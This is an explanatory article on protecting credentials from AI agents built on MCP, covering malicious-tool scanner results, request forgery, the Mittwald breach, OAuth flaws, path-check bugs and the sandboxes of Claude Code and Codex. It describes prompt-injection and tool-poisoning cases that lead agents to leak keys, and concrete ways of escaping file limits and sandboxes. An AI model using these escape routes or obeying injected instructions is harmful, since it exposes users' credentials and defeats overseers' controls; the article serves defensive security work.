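Few users will review the code of every update, so it would help if software could. *MalTool* (February 2026) tested six scanners on 5,727 malicious tools, which the researchers made by inserting harmful functions into real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of the altered tools, and all of them carried out the attack while still doing their advertised jobs, as postmark-mcp did. They also tested the scanners on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they treated as harmless.

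The harmful functions covered 13 behaviours, including deleting files and wasting processor time. The table shows the three most relevant to stealing credentials. The last column combines the paper's results for 11 categories of harmless tools.

| Scanner | Missed when the tool sent its input out | Missed when it sent a local file out | Missed when it read a `.env` file | Harmless repositories flagged |
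|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 13% | 5% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 60% | 61% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 49% | 67% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 20% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 66% | 36% | 71% | 36% |
| All six combined | 9% | 8% | 4% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus products, was almost useless here. All six scanners combined caught the largest number of malicious tools but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless repositories. A warning from the combination is weak evidence, because it was only about 1.4 times as likely for a tool that sent files out as for a harmless repository. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

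*MalTool* concludes that existing scanners are not very effective. That is fair across all 13 behaviours, but it understates how well Cisco's scanner detects tools that send data out. The scanner caught 80% of the tools that sent a local file and 86% of those that sent their input, and it flagged only about 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories. It missed most of the tools that read a `.env` file, but those tools did not send the contents anywhere, and many legitimate tools load their own keys from such a file.

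The results may still overstate how well Cisco's scanner would have detected postmark-mcp. The test tools opened a separate connection to the attacker's address, whereas postmark-mcp only added a recipient to a request it would have made anyway, which is presumably harder to notice in a single version of the code. Koi's software flagged a change in behaviour between versions. This method is promising, but it can't detect a package that is malicious from its first release.

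### Honest servers that send requests to the wrong place

A server can also expose credentials without any malicious code. Contentful, a service for managing website content, had an MCP server with tools for exporting and importing data. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) reports that these tools let the model set which host the server contacted. The server then sent its own access token to that host, as it would to Contentful.

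An attacker could exploit this by getting the model to enter the attacker's host. The server would send the token there, even though the token never appeared in the model's context. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Kenney and colleagues recommend, is not enough if the model can choose where the server sends them. Setting the host in the server's configuration would be safer.

#### Request forgery

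Security researchers call the more general problem server-side request forgery. A server accepts an address from a caller and fetches it without checking where it leads. The server usually runs inside a company's network, so it may be able to reach databases and administration pages that outsiders cannot. On many cloud machines, it can also reach an internal service that supplies temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. If the caller supplies that service's address and the server returns what it fetched, the caller gets those credentials.

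*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the same flaw in five MCP servers, all found by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Google's MCP server for databases did not check the network addresses it contacted or restrict redirects, so a crafted argument could send its requests to internal systems. The flaw in Google's server had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. The other four servers belonged to JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

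JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched web content. One checked the address against an allow-list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. They show that the flaw is not specific to one company or library, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is, because he found them by looking for it. A survey of 118 MCP servers found 253 vulnerabilities of various kinds, or just over two per server, so flaws in general seem to be common.

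Checking the address once may not stop DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless machine when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server makes the request. Google's fix guards against this and lets operators allow or block ranges of network addresses. The server also has to check redirects, since a harmless address can forward the request to an internal one.

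An MCP client can have the same flaw. During sign-in, the client fetches addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server could supply internal ones. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients block private network addresses, require encrypted connections and check every redirect. It also suggests sending these requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations, which would protect clients whose developers forgot a check.

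### The Mittwald breach

Attackers have begun to look for flaws in MCP servers. The security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded live attacks that included credential theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). A real server with many customers is a more valuable target, as shown by the breach at Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant.

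David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises the company's own account:

- **21 October 2026:** The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server.
- **23 October onwards:** The attacker opened test accounts and behaved much like an ordinary customer.
- **27 October:** The attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.
- **4 November:** Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off.
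- **6 November:** Mittwald finished examining 56 compromised customer projects and found no others.

The attacker read customers' session tokens but not their passwords. A service issues a session token after a user logs in, so someone who steals one does not need the password or a second login step. Each token gave access to every project its owner could manage. Many of Mittwald's customers are web agencies, so one token could have given access to several clients' websites.

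Mittwald thinks the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company offered no other evidence, and ordinary scripts can be just as fast. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the attacker had to deceive a customer's AI assistant.

By 13 November, Mittwald had still not explained the flaw or said whether it was in its own code or in an MCP library, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026). The MCP server was still offline. A second attack, on the night before 12 November, had used a flaw in the company's website. The MCP breach is good evidence of how much damage a vulnerable MCP server can do, but it gives other developers little idea of what to fix.

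### A login that went to the wrong service

MCP's rules for remote logins build on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. A typical login works like this:

1. The MCP client asks the MCP server which login service to use.
2. The client sends the user's browser to that service, where the user signs in and approves the request.
3. The login service sends back a short-lived authorization code through the browser.
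4. The client sends the code to the login service, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.

The proof in step 4 can include a client secret, which is effectively the application's password. It can also include a PKCE key, a one-time value showing that the same client started and finished the login. PKCE is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen authorization code.

In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python development kit disclosed a flaw in this process. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), affected clients did not always check the server's answer in step 1. A malicious server could name a login service run by the attacker, or supply login details that named the real service but gave the attacker's address for step 4.

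The user would sign in on the genuine page and see nothing wrong. The client would then send the authorization code, the client secret and the PKCE key to the attacker, who could exchange them for a valid access token at the real service. PKCE offered no protection because the client sent the attacker the key along with the code. The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test.

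The client secret is probably the most serious loss, since it works until someone changes it. Applications that log in as themselves, without a user, were easier to attack because nobody had to approve a sign-in. The flaw did not affect local connections or MCP servers built with the kit.

#### Issuer checks

An issuer check confirms that the client is dealing with the login service it expected. The security researcher felixbillieres described the same kind of weakness in early 2026, when a public proposal to make such a check mandatory in MCP already existed. The US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP in May, and the protocol's July revision added issuer checks.

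The proposal relied on RFC 9207, an existing internet standard under which the login service includes its own identifier when it returns the authorization code in step 3. If the server named the attacker's login service but the user signed in with Google, the identifiers would not match, and the client would stop before sending anything in step 4.

That comparison does not cover every version of the attack. If the login details name the real service and change only the address for step 4, the identifiers still match, so the client also has to confirm that the details came from the service they name. An application that logs in without a user skips steps 2 and 3, so it never receives an identifier to compare.

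Developers of such applications therefore have to specify which login service their credentials belong to. The Python kit's fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, let them do this, but the maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing" for these applications until the developers specify the service. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Some developers will probably install the update and assume they are safe.

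### Rules that limit what a token can do

An issuer check helps a client send its credentials to the right place. MCP also has rules about which tokens a server may accept and what it may do with them. These rules reduce the harm if a token reaches the wrong person.

#### Tokens for one server only

Suppose an employee uses the same company login service for a weather server and a file server. If the file server accepts any valid token from that service, whoever runs the weather server can take the employee's token and use it to read files. To prevent this, the login service can specify in each token which server it is for, called its audience. *Security Best Practices* requires an MCP server to reject any token not issued specifically for that server.

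Some widely available software has made this rule hard to follow. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that servers built with MCP's official TypeScript kit could accept tokens meant for another service. To fix this, developers had to install the update released in October and also change a setting. FastMCP, a library for building servers, had a more basic problem. According to an entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, its tokens did not record which server they were for, so a server could not check whether a token was meant for it.

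#### No passing tokens through

An MCP server often has to call another service. MCP prohibits the simplest way to do this, which is to forward the token the server received from the client. The server should instead get a separate token for the second service. If the same token works on both, the client can call the second service directly and avoid any limits or monitoring on the MCP server. With a forwarded token, the second service's logs may also show the wrong source for the request, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

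#### The confused deputy

A server with its own token can be tricked into using it for the wrong person, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The online-shopping software company commercetools (2026) fixed a simple case in June. Its MCP server had used its own stored token when a request arrived without one, so a stranger who could reach the server might have been able to act with the server's access. The new version rejects requests without a token.

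A less obvious case occurs when an MCP server handles logins for many clients but uses a single client ID with the login service behind it:

1. A user signs in through the MCP server and approves access. The login service stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it does not have to ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gets the user to click a link.
3. The login service recognises the cookie and the shared client ID, so it skips the approval screen.
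4. The MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's client, which can use it to act as the user.

The login service works as intended here, because it cannot tell the clients apart. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports one-click account takeovers of this general kind in servers run by several well-known organisations. MCP therefore requires the server to ask for approval separately for each client before it contacts the login service. The approval page must show the client's name, the access it requests and where the code will be sent.

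#### Narrow scopes and short lifetimes

Limiting a token's scope (the actions it permits) to one project or to read-only access would have greatly reduced the damage from each theft at Mittwald. KIberblick recommends that users of similar servers elsewhere check whether they can restrict their tokens this way. But an agent with a read-only token cannot change a website, which may be what the customer wanted it for.

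A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token. Mittwald's setup guide recommended a login method with short-lived tokens, although it is not clear whether the attacker read those tokens. Short lifetimes would not have helped much if the attacker could keep reading new tokens during the eight days before Mittwald noticed. They help more when a token leaks once, such as in a log file that someone finds months later.

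None of these rules would have stopped postmark-mcp, because its users had given it a valid credential for sending email and it used the credential for that.

### When a state handle is a secret

MCP's July 2026 revision removed session identifiers, which the client's software used to send in a header that the model did not see. A server can instead track an unfinished travel booking, for example, by giving the model an identifier called a state handle.

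Handles are much more exposed than session identifiers were, and could give attackers a new secret to steal. The handle is in the model's context, so an injected instruction could get the model to send it to someone, and logs or memory files may keep a copy. How much this matters depends on what the server does when someone else presents the handle.

A handle is harmless on its own if the server checks the access token on every request and confirms that the handle belongs to that token's user. A thief who used the stolen booking handle while logged in to another account would get an error. But if the server accepts the handle as proof of identity, the handle is a credential, and anyone who has it can change the booking.

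MCP's *Security Best Practices* has long prohibited servers from using sessions to authenticate users. It recommends storing session data under a combination of the session identifier and the user's ID, which the server takes from the access token, not from anything the client claims. The same approach works for state handles.

The server has to identify the individual user, not only the application. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* describes a flaw in how MCP's Python SDK checked who was using a session. Companies whose users all connect through one shared OAuth client had to install the update and also make sure that the server recorded the user's ID from each token. Otherwise, the server could separate sessions only by application, so it could not tell one employee's session from a colleague's.

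If a server has no login, anyone who has a handle can use it, so the handle should be random, expire quickly and protect nothing valuable. A handle can also reveal information if the server stores unencrypted data in it, such as the traveller's name. Local servers are less of a concern because they normally accept requests only from the application that started them.

Checking who owns a handle does not stop an injected instruction from making the user's own agent misuse it, because the request carries the right token. But an attacker who can do that doesn't need to steal the handle. The same attack was possible with session identifiers, which the client attached to the agent's calls automatically.

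## Restricting which files an agent can reach

In Invariant Labs' first demonstration of tool poisoning, hidden instructions in a tool for adding numbers led the agent to send the user's private SSH key, which was in a file the agent could open. Path restrictions can prevent this by limiting file operations to named directories. The agent then cannot read or leak files outside those directories, even if the model follows every instruction an attacker plants.

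The argument has four premises, and any of them can be false:

- The restriction covers every program that acts for the agent. An email tool that attaches a file by its path reads the file itself, so the contents can leave without entering the model's context.
- The software that enforces the restriction identifies files correctly. A path can appear to be inside an allowed directory when the file is somewhere else.
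- Neither the agent nor an attacker can lift the restriction, for example by changing a settings file.
- The agent cannot get the same secret from another place, such as an environment variable or an old email.

### Allowed directories in the reference server

The MCP project publishes a reference filesystem server, which came from Anthropic and lets an agent read, write, search and move files. The user names the allowed directories when starting the server, usually in the host's configuration file:

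```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/mnt/finance/data"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

With this configuration, the agent should be able to open anything under `/mnt/finance/data` and nothing else. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, the limit applies to all the server's file operations, and the server needs at least one allowed directory to operate.

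The server runs as an ordinary program under the user's account, so the operating system lets it open any file the user can. Only the server's own code keeps the agent inside `/mnt/finance/data`. Each time a tool call includes a path, that code checks whether the path leads to a file inside the directory, and until July 2025 this check could go wrong in two ways.

### Why comparing the start of a path fails

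Anthropic's filesystem MCP server used to allow any path that started with the same characters as an allowed directory. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` and also has a folder called `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. The second path starts with the first, so the agent could access both folders.

The two folders are siblings, which becomes obvious when the paths are split at the slashes. The allowed path has the components `mnt`, `finance` and `data`, and the other has `mnt`, `finance` and `data-archived`. The third components differ, so the second folder cannot be inside the first. Python has a function for each kind of comparison:

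```python
from pathlib import Path

allowed = "/mnt/finance/data"
requested = "/mnt/finance/data-archived"

requested.startswith(allowed)             # True, which is wrong
Path(requested).is_relative_to(allowed)   # False, which is right
```

This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US government's entry for it, NVD's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber, who works for the security company Cymulate, says he reported the flaw to Anthropic on 30 March 2025 and that it was fixed on 1 July. Embrace The Red found the same flaw independently in what its author calls a quick review of the source code, so other people could easily have found it in the three months before the fix.

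The flaw exposed only files and folders whose names began with the allowed directory's name. These can include backups and old copies, which people often name by adding a word to the original name. An old copy of a project may well contain keys that still work.

### Symbolic links and a faulty fallback

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the file at that path instead. A link at `/mnt/finance/data/report` could therefore point to a private key in the user's home directory, even though the link itself is inside the allowed directory.

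The reference server's developers had anticipated this. Their code followed links to find the real location of a file and checked that location too. But Beber found that a mistake in the error handling cancelled the check:

1. The agent asks for `/mnt/finance/data/report`. The path starts with the allowed directory, so it passes the first check.
2. The server follows the link, finds that the real file is outside the allowed directory, and raises an error.
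3. The code that catches this error exists for a different purpose. A file that the agent is about to create has no real location yet, so looking it up also causes an error. The handler treats both errors as a sign of a new file.
4. For a new file, the handler checks only the parent directory of the requested path. That directory is `/mnt/finance/data`, which is allowed, so the handler approves the original path.
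5. The tool opens the path, and the operating system follows the link to the private key.

The check had already produced the right answer in step 2. This flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was more serious than the prefix flaw because a link can point anywhere on the computer. It also affected writing files. Beber used a link to write a file that macOS runs at login, so he could run a program of his choice.

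An attacker still needed to put a link somewhere the server would accept, and the reference server has no tool for creating links. In Beber's demonstration, another user of the same computer created the link. A more realistic route for an outsider is probably a downloaded project or synchronised folder that already contains one. The attack would have been much harder for someone who could only send the user email.

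During the test, Claude read a directory that was not on its list of allowed directories, then noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the first fixed versions. They fix the prefix flaw too.

### How to check a path correctly

A correct check has to establish which file the operating system will open. It takes four steps.

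The software resolves the real path of both the requested file and the allowed directory by following every symbolic link and working out every `..`, which means "go up one directory". The allowed directory is included because it may itself be behind a link. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents `safe_join`, a function in MCP's Python development kit that resolves paths this way and rejects absolute ones. In Python, joining `/data` and `/etc/passwd` produces `/etc/passwd`, so an absolute path from the model would otherwise silently replace the allowed directory.

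**Path checks should compare whole components.** The real path is acceptable only if it begins with all the components of the allowed directory. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110* reports that the reference server's fix replaced the old comparison with a dedicated function that checks this.

**New files need a separate check.** If the file does not exist, the software resolves its parent directory and checks that instead. It should do so only when the error means that the file is missing, and an "access denied" error must end the operation. A link can also point to a file that does not exist yet. The link's parent directory then passes the check, but writing through the link creates a file somewhere else. The reference server now avoids this, as the code in Glama's *write_file* shows. It first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. If something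 does, it writes to a temporary file and renames it over whatever has that name, which replaces a link without following it.

**Checking and opening a file in one step.** If another process replaces a directory with a link after the software checks a path but before it opens the file, the software opens a different file from the one it checked. Resolving the path again just before opening the file shortens this interval but does not remove it. The solution is to have the operating system check the path as it opens the file. On Linux, a program can open a file relative to a directory with the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option, and Ubuntu's manual explains that the operation fails if any part of the path leads outside that directory. The Go programming language has offered a similar facility, `os.Root`, since version 1.24.

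Node.js, which runs the reference server, lacks the necessary functions. The Go Blog warns that even `os.Root` is open to this kind of race when it has to rely on Node's file functions. The way the reference server writes files avoids much of the problem, but a small interval presumably remains when it reads them. To exploit it, an attacker would need a process that can change files inside the allowed directory at exactly the right moment. Someone who can only send text to the agent cannot do this unless the agent also has a tool that runs programs.

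A tool that works through many files also has to repeat the check for each one. A search might start in an allowed directory and, three levels down, come across a link to a forbidden one.

The details are easy to get wrong, even for a careful developer. PyPI's *fsguard-mcp* describes a small server written specifically to avoid the reference server's mistakes. Security reviews before its release still found two working ways to reach files outside the allowed directories. One used `..` in paths that did not exist yet. It worked on Linux and macOS but not on Windows, where the developer's tests had all passed. The other used a setting in a git repository that redirected later git operations to a different directory, so correctly checking the repository's own path did not prevent the escape.

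### The same mistakes in other software

Other developers have made the same mistakes since the reference server's fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a filesystem server that checked the path first and resolved links only when it opened the file, so a link inside the allowed directory could be used to read files outside it. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation* describes the same error in a server called fast-filesystem-mcp. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026) recorded a path flaw in a third server, in the function that decided whether a path was allowed.

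The Claude Code flaw described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) is the most instructive because each part of the product worked roughly as intended. Claude Code could run shell commands in a sandbox, where the operating system stopped them from writing outside the project. The main program ran outside the sandbox and would not normally write outside the project without asking the user. But a sandboxed command could create a link inside the project that pointed outside it. When the main program later wrote to a path within that link, it followed the link and changed a file outside the project without asking.

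An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read could have combined the two parts to run code outside the sandbox, which neither part allowed alone. There, the code could read any of the user's files. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and the MITRE entry lists no known exploitation.

*iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a review posted to the oss-security mailing list in September 2026, reported a flaw in one server and compared it with several others. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, built the server and tested it. A direct request for a file behind a forbidden link failed with the correct error, but a search of the directory above it returned the file's contents, because the server checked links only at the starting point of a search.

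The reference server and two others checked every entry, and Eve concluded that the problem was "not systemic". Another server was not advertised as confining the agent. Eve's finding is good news for most users, since the reference server alone has about 2.8 million downloads a month by Eve's count. It is weaker evidence about the many smaller servers, because Eve named only five servers and one had a serious flaw. Choosing a widely used server and keeping it up to date would avoid all the known flaws in filesystem servers described here, but new flaws could be found in any server.

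### A rule, a check or a sandbox

A developer who wants to keep an agent out of a directory can put the limit in three places.

| Where the limit is | What enforces it | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | The model's judgement | An injected instruction or an ordinary mistake |
| A check inside one tool | That tool's code | A flaw in the check, or any other tool that can open files |
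| A sandbox around the whole process | The operating system | A flaw in the sandbox, rules that allow too much, or a program outside it |

A rule in the prompt, such as "do not read files outside this folder", is worth having because it may prevent careless leaks, but it gives little protection against an attacker. In *The Framing Gap*, GPT-4o leaked a token about as often with a confidentiality policy as without one.

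A check inside a tool does not depend on the model, but it controls only that tool. Suppose an agent uses the filesystem server with `/mnt/finance/data` as the allowed directory, and the server's check is perfect. The agent also has a shell tool that runs commands on the user's computer. If the model follows an injected instruction to get the SSH key, it can run a command that prints the file. The command doesn't go through the filesystem server, and the operating system allows it because it runs under the account of the user, who owns the file.

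The developer could try to block such commands, but almost any program can open a file. A filter that rejects the usual command for printing files would miss a short Python script, and a filter that also rejects Python scripts would miss a build tool that runs one. The agent often writes such scripts in its normal work. A coding agent allowed to run only a few approved commands is less exposed, but one of those commands is likely to be the project's test suite, which can contain any code.

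A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system applies the rules whenever any program tries to open a file. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, permission rules are checked against a command's text before it runs, whereas the sandbox limits the running process "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The filesystem server can have this kind of protection too. Its documentation describes how to run it in a Docker container that contains only the directories the user mounts. The user can make any of these read-only. A link to a private key in the user's home directory would then fail, because links are resolved inside the container and the home directory is not there. This setup would have made both of the 2025 flaws much less serious.

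### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both run shell commands in a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and mainly bubblewrap on Linux. Their default settings differ, but neither tool's defaults stop commands from reading credential files.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| What commands can read by default | The whole computer, apart from certain directories | Broadly the whole computer |
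| Where commands can write by default | The working directory and a temporary directory | The workspace and temporary directories |
| If the computer cannot enforce the sandbox | Runs commands without it | Refuses to run the command |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Supported |
| Covers MCP servers | No | No |

#### Claude Code

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code allows commands to read credential files by default and has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Users have to name the files themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the working directories.

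This default is risky because, in the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking. A command that prints a private key is within the default limits, so it can run without a prompt and put the key in the model's context. The sandbox may stop the command from sending the key out, but the agent's other tools run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its built-in file tools, its web tools or local MCP servers. A sandbox rule against reading a directory therefore does not stop the Read tool, as a University of Vermont guide for staff and students explains. Claude Code applies its permission rules against reading to both the Read tool and the sandbox, so a permission rule is the better choice for a directory such as `~/.ssh`, provided that the sandbox is on. Neither kind of rule stops a local MCP server, which runs with the user's full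 access.

Several other defaults favour convenience:

- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes it refuse to start.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the command simply runs. Users can turn these retries off.
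- A project's own settings file can list commands to run outside the sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has locked the sandbox settings. The usual permission rules still apply to these commands.

The last of these matters when a user downloads someone else's project, because the project's author may also have written its settings. The sandbox does prevent commands from changing Claude Code's settings, the project's list of MCP servers and the scripts that run when a shell starts. Without that protection, an injected instruction could get the agent to run a sandboxed command that loosens the rules for the next command.

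Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program if the user wants one boundary around everything. This takes more work to set up, and the agent can't reach anything on the computer that the user forgot to include. But it is the only one of these arrangements that also covers the file tools and local MCP servers, so it is probably worth the extra work for an agent that reads text from strangers and runs unattended.

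#### Codex

Codex's sandbox is on by default. OpenAI describes `workspace-write` as the default mode for local work, and according to its *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default. The rules that Codex generates, reproduced in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), allow all file reads on macOS and make the whole file system available as read-only on Linux.

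A user can narrow this with a permission profile, a feature still in beta. The following profile uses settings from OpenAI's *Permissions*:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-only"

[permissions.project-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.project-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
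```

The `:root` line blocks the whole disk, and the `:minimal` line restores access to the system files that common tools need to run. The last line blocks files such as `.env` inside the project. More specific rules override broader ones, so the agent can still work on the rest of the project.

The `.env` rule matches only names that end in `.env`, so it misses `.env.local`, a common name for a file with a developer's own keys. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, and in this example it searches only three levels deep. It would presumably miss deeper files and any added later. Keeping credentials out of the project is more reliable than trying to list the name of every file that might contain them.

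The `:minimal` option shows that a narrower default is possible, although it would break some tools, such as Git, which reads the user's settings from the home directory. Both companies seem to have prioritized an agent that works immediately over one that cannot read old keys. This is easier to defend for Codex, since its commands cannot use the network by default. But a command can still print a key into the model's context, and OpenAI notes that MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls. An agent with an email connector could therefore send the key by email.

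### What Roots did

MCP's Roots feature let a client give a server a list of directories, such as the project that the user had open in an editor, but nothing in the protocol could stop the server from opening other files. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025) only recommended that servers respect the boundaries set by roots, although its description of roots as defining "the boundaries of where servers can operate" suggested a security boundary.

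The current Model Context Protocol text says much more clearly that the protocol does not enforce roots, which it calls "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism." A server could ignore the list of roots maliciously or misunderstand it by accident.

The reference filesystem server did enforce roots in its own code, but any roots the client supplied completely replaced the directories named when the server started, which could surprise an administrator. If someone started the server with only `/mnt/finance/data` and then connected a client that supplied the user's whole home directory, the agent would have access to the home directory. The documentation recommended Roots as the more flexible method, and it was, but the client's ability to replace the startup directories made them a weak limit on the agent's access.

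The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated Roots. The feature still works, but new software should not use it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* sets a minimum of twelve months before removal, so Roots will remain until at least July 2027. The revision also removed the notification sent to a server when its roots changed.

MCP's suggested replacements are to name directories in tool parameters, in resource addresses or in the server's configuration. The model writes the parameters of a tool call, so an injected instruction could change a directory named there. Parameters are fine for telling a server which folder to work on, but the limit on file access belongs in the server's configuration, where the model cannot edit it. The server's code still has to enforce that limit, and a sandbox is a sensible precaution in case it doesn't.

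### What path limits leave exposed

Even a perfect path restriction protects only the files outside it. Many of the credentials an agent might leak are somewhere else.

**Keys inside the project.** A coding agent needs to read the project, including any files that contain keys. The user can block individual files, as in the Codex example, but the agent may need a key to run the program it is working on. Blocking the file then makes tests fail, and the user is likely to unblock it.

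A process can read environment variables without opening a file. Claude Code can remove these variables before it runs a sandboxed command, even if the user has turned off its file restrictions, but the user has to list which ones to remove.

**Mailboxes and other online accounts.** The Gmail agent reads messages from Google's servers, so file rules don't stop it from reading the reset links and one-time codes in them. A narrower token scope might help, but only if the service offers one that excludes the sensitive messages.

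Blocking the original file does not keep a key from the agent if the key is already in its context, either because a user pasted it into the conversation or because a tool printed it.

Path limits are very useful for a coding agent on a developer's own computer, where SSH keys and cloud credentials are stored in well-known files that the agent rarely needs. They do almost nothing for an agent that only handles email.

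### Credential brokers

When an agent needs a credential to do its job, the user can keep the credential in a separate process, called a credential broker, that lets the agent use it without seeing it. Kenney and colleagues tested such a design.

Claude Code has a version for shell commands, which Anthropic calls masking. With a GitHub token, it works like this:

1. The user marks the variable that holds the token as masked, and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it.
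2. When a sandboxed command reads the variable, it gets a placeholder that is valid only for that session.
3. The command sends a request to GitHub with the placeholder where the token should be. The request goes through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and passes the request to GitHub.

The command works normally, but neither it nor its logs contain the token. If an injected instruction makes the agent print the variable and email the result to an attacker, the attacker receives a useless placeholder. This protects a key that the agent needs, which blocking a file cannot do.

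Masking takes some care to set up. The proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic to replace the placeholder, which requires an experimental setting. If the user forgets it, the placeholder goes to GitHub unchanged and the login fails without exposing the token. Other mistakes can expose the secret. If the user does not name a host for a token, the proxy will send the real value to every host on the sandbox's allowed list. If the user masks part of a file and the pattern for finding the secret matches nothing, Claude Code gives a warning by default and leaves the whole file readable. On macOS, it cannot mask files, so it blocks them. A project's own settings cannot turn masking on, which is sensible because masking authorises the proxy to send out a real credential.

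OpenAI uses a simpler method for the cloud version of Codex. Setup scripts can use the secrets a user configures while they install the project's software, and Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work. This requires no proxy, but it only helps with credentials that the agent does not need later, such as a key for downloading private packages. It would not suit a key for testing a payment service, because the agent would need that key while it works.

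A broker should also insert the credential only where the service expects one, usually in a particular header. If it replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host, an attacker could get the agent to post the placeholder as a public comment on GitHub, and the comment would contain the real token. The model should not be able to choose the host either, as the flaw in Contentful's MCP server showed.

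The broker protects the credential but does not prevent the agent from misusing it. If the agent can read a password in a private repository and write to a public one, the broker will authenticate both requests, and the agent can publish the password. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the attacker never needed the user's token, so hiding it from the agent would have made no difference. A stolen token is still usually worse than a misused one, because the attacker can keep using it from any computer after the agent has stopped.

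## Restricting where an agent can send, and asking a person first

A file sandbox does little for an email agent, but developers can still control what the agent sends. Software can check an outgoing message for secrets, compare its recipient with a list, or track where the values in it came from. Developers can also split the agent so that the part that reads strangers' text cannot decide what to send. If these measures don't determine whether a message should be sent, the software can ask the user.

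### One email task and four defences

Suppose a user asks the email agent to send a summary of Ariel's marketing plan to the designer she mentions. Ariel's latest email gives the address of Priya, a freelance designer the user has never written to. The agent's search for the plan also finds a message in which an attacker asks for the user's latest password-reset link. A good defence would stop the link from reaching the attacker and let the summary reach Priya.

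| Defence | What it must recognise | Reset link to the attacker | Summary to Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The secret | Stops it if the filter recognises the link | Lets it through |
| Destination allow-list | The recipient | Stops it | Stops it until the user adds Priya |
| Data-flow tracking | Where each value came from | Stops it | Asks the user, because her address came from an email |
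| Planner and reader split | Nothing in the message | The plan has no step that sends it | Lets it through, but an attacker might change the address |

#### Content filters

A content filter reads each outgoing message and blocks any that contain a secret. It may look for known credentials or for typical patterns, such as the opening characters that a company's API keys share. It doesn't check the recipient, so Priya gets her summary without any setup.

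A filter that uses a list of known credentials can catch the agent's own keys, but not a new reset link. Pattern matching catches many links and keys, but can miss passwords made of ordinary words. Filters that match a secret's text also miss altered forms of it. In *The Framing Gap*, a filter that searched for the exact token barely reduced leaks when the attacker asked for the token in altered form. An improved version caught the alterations the researchers had planned for, but missed some others. Agents also leaked credentials on SafeClawArena's hardened platform, even though it checks outputs.

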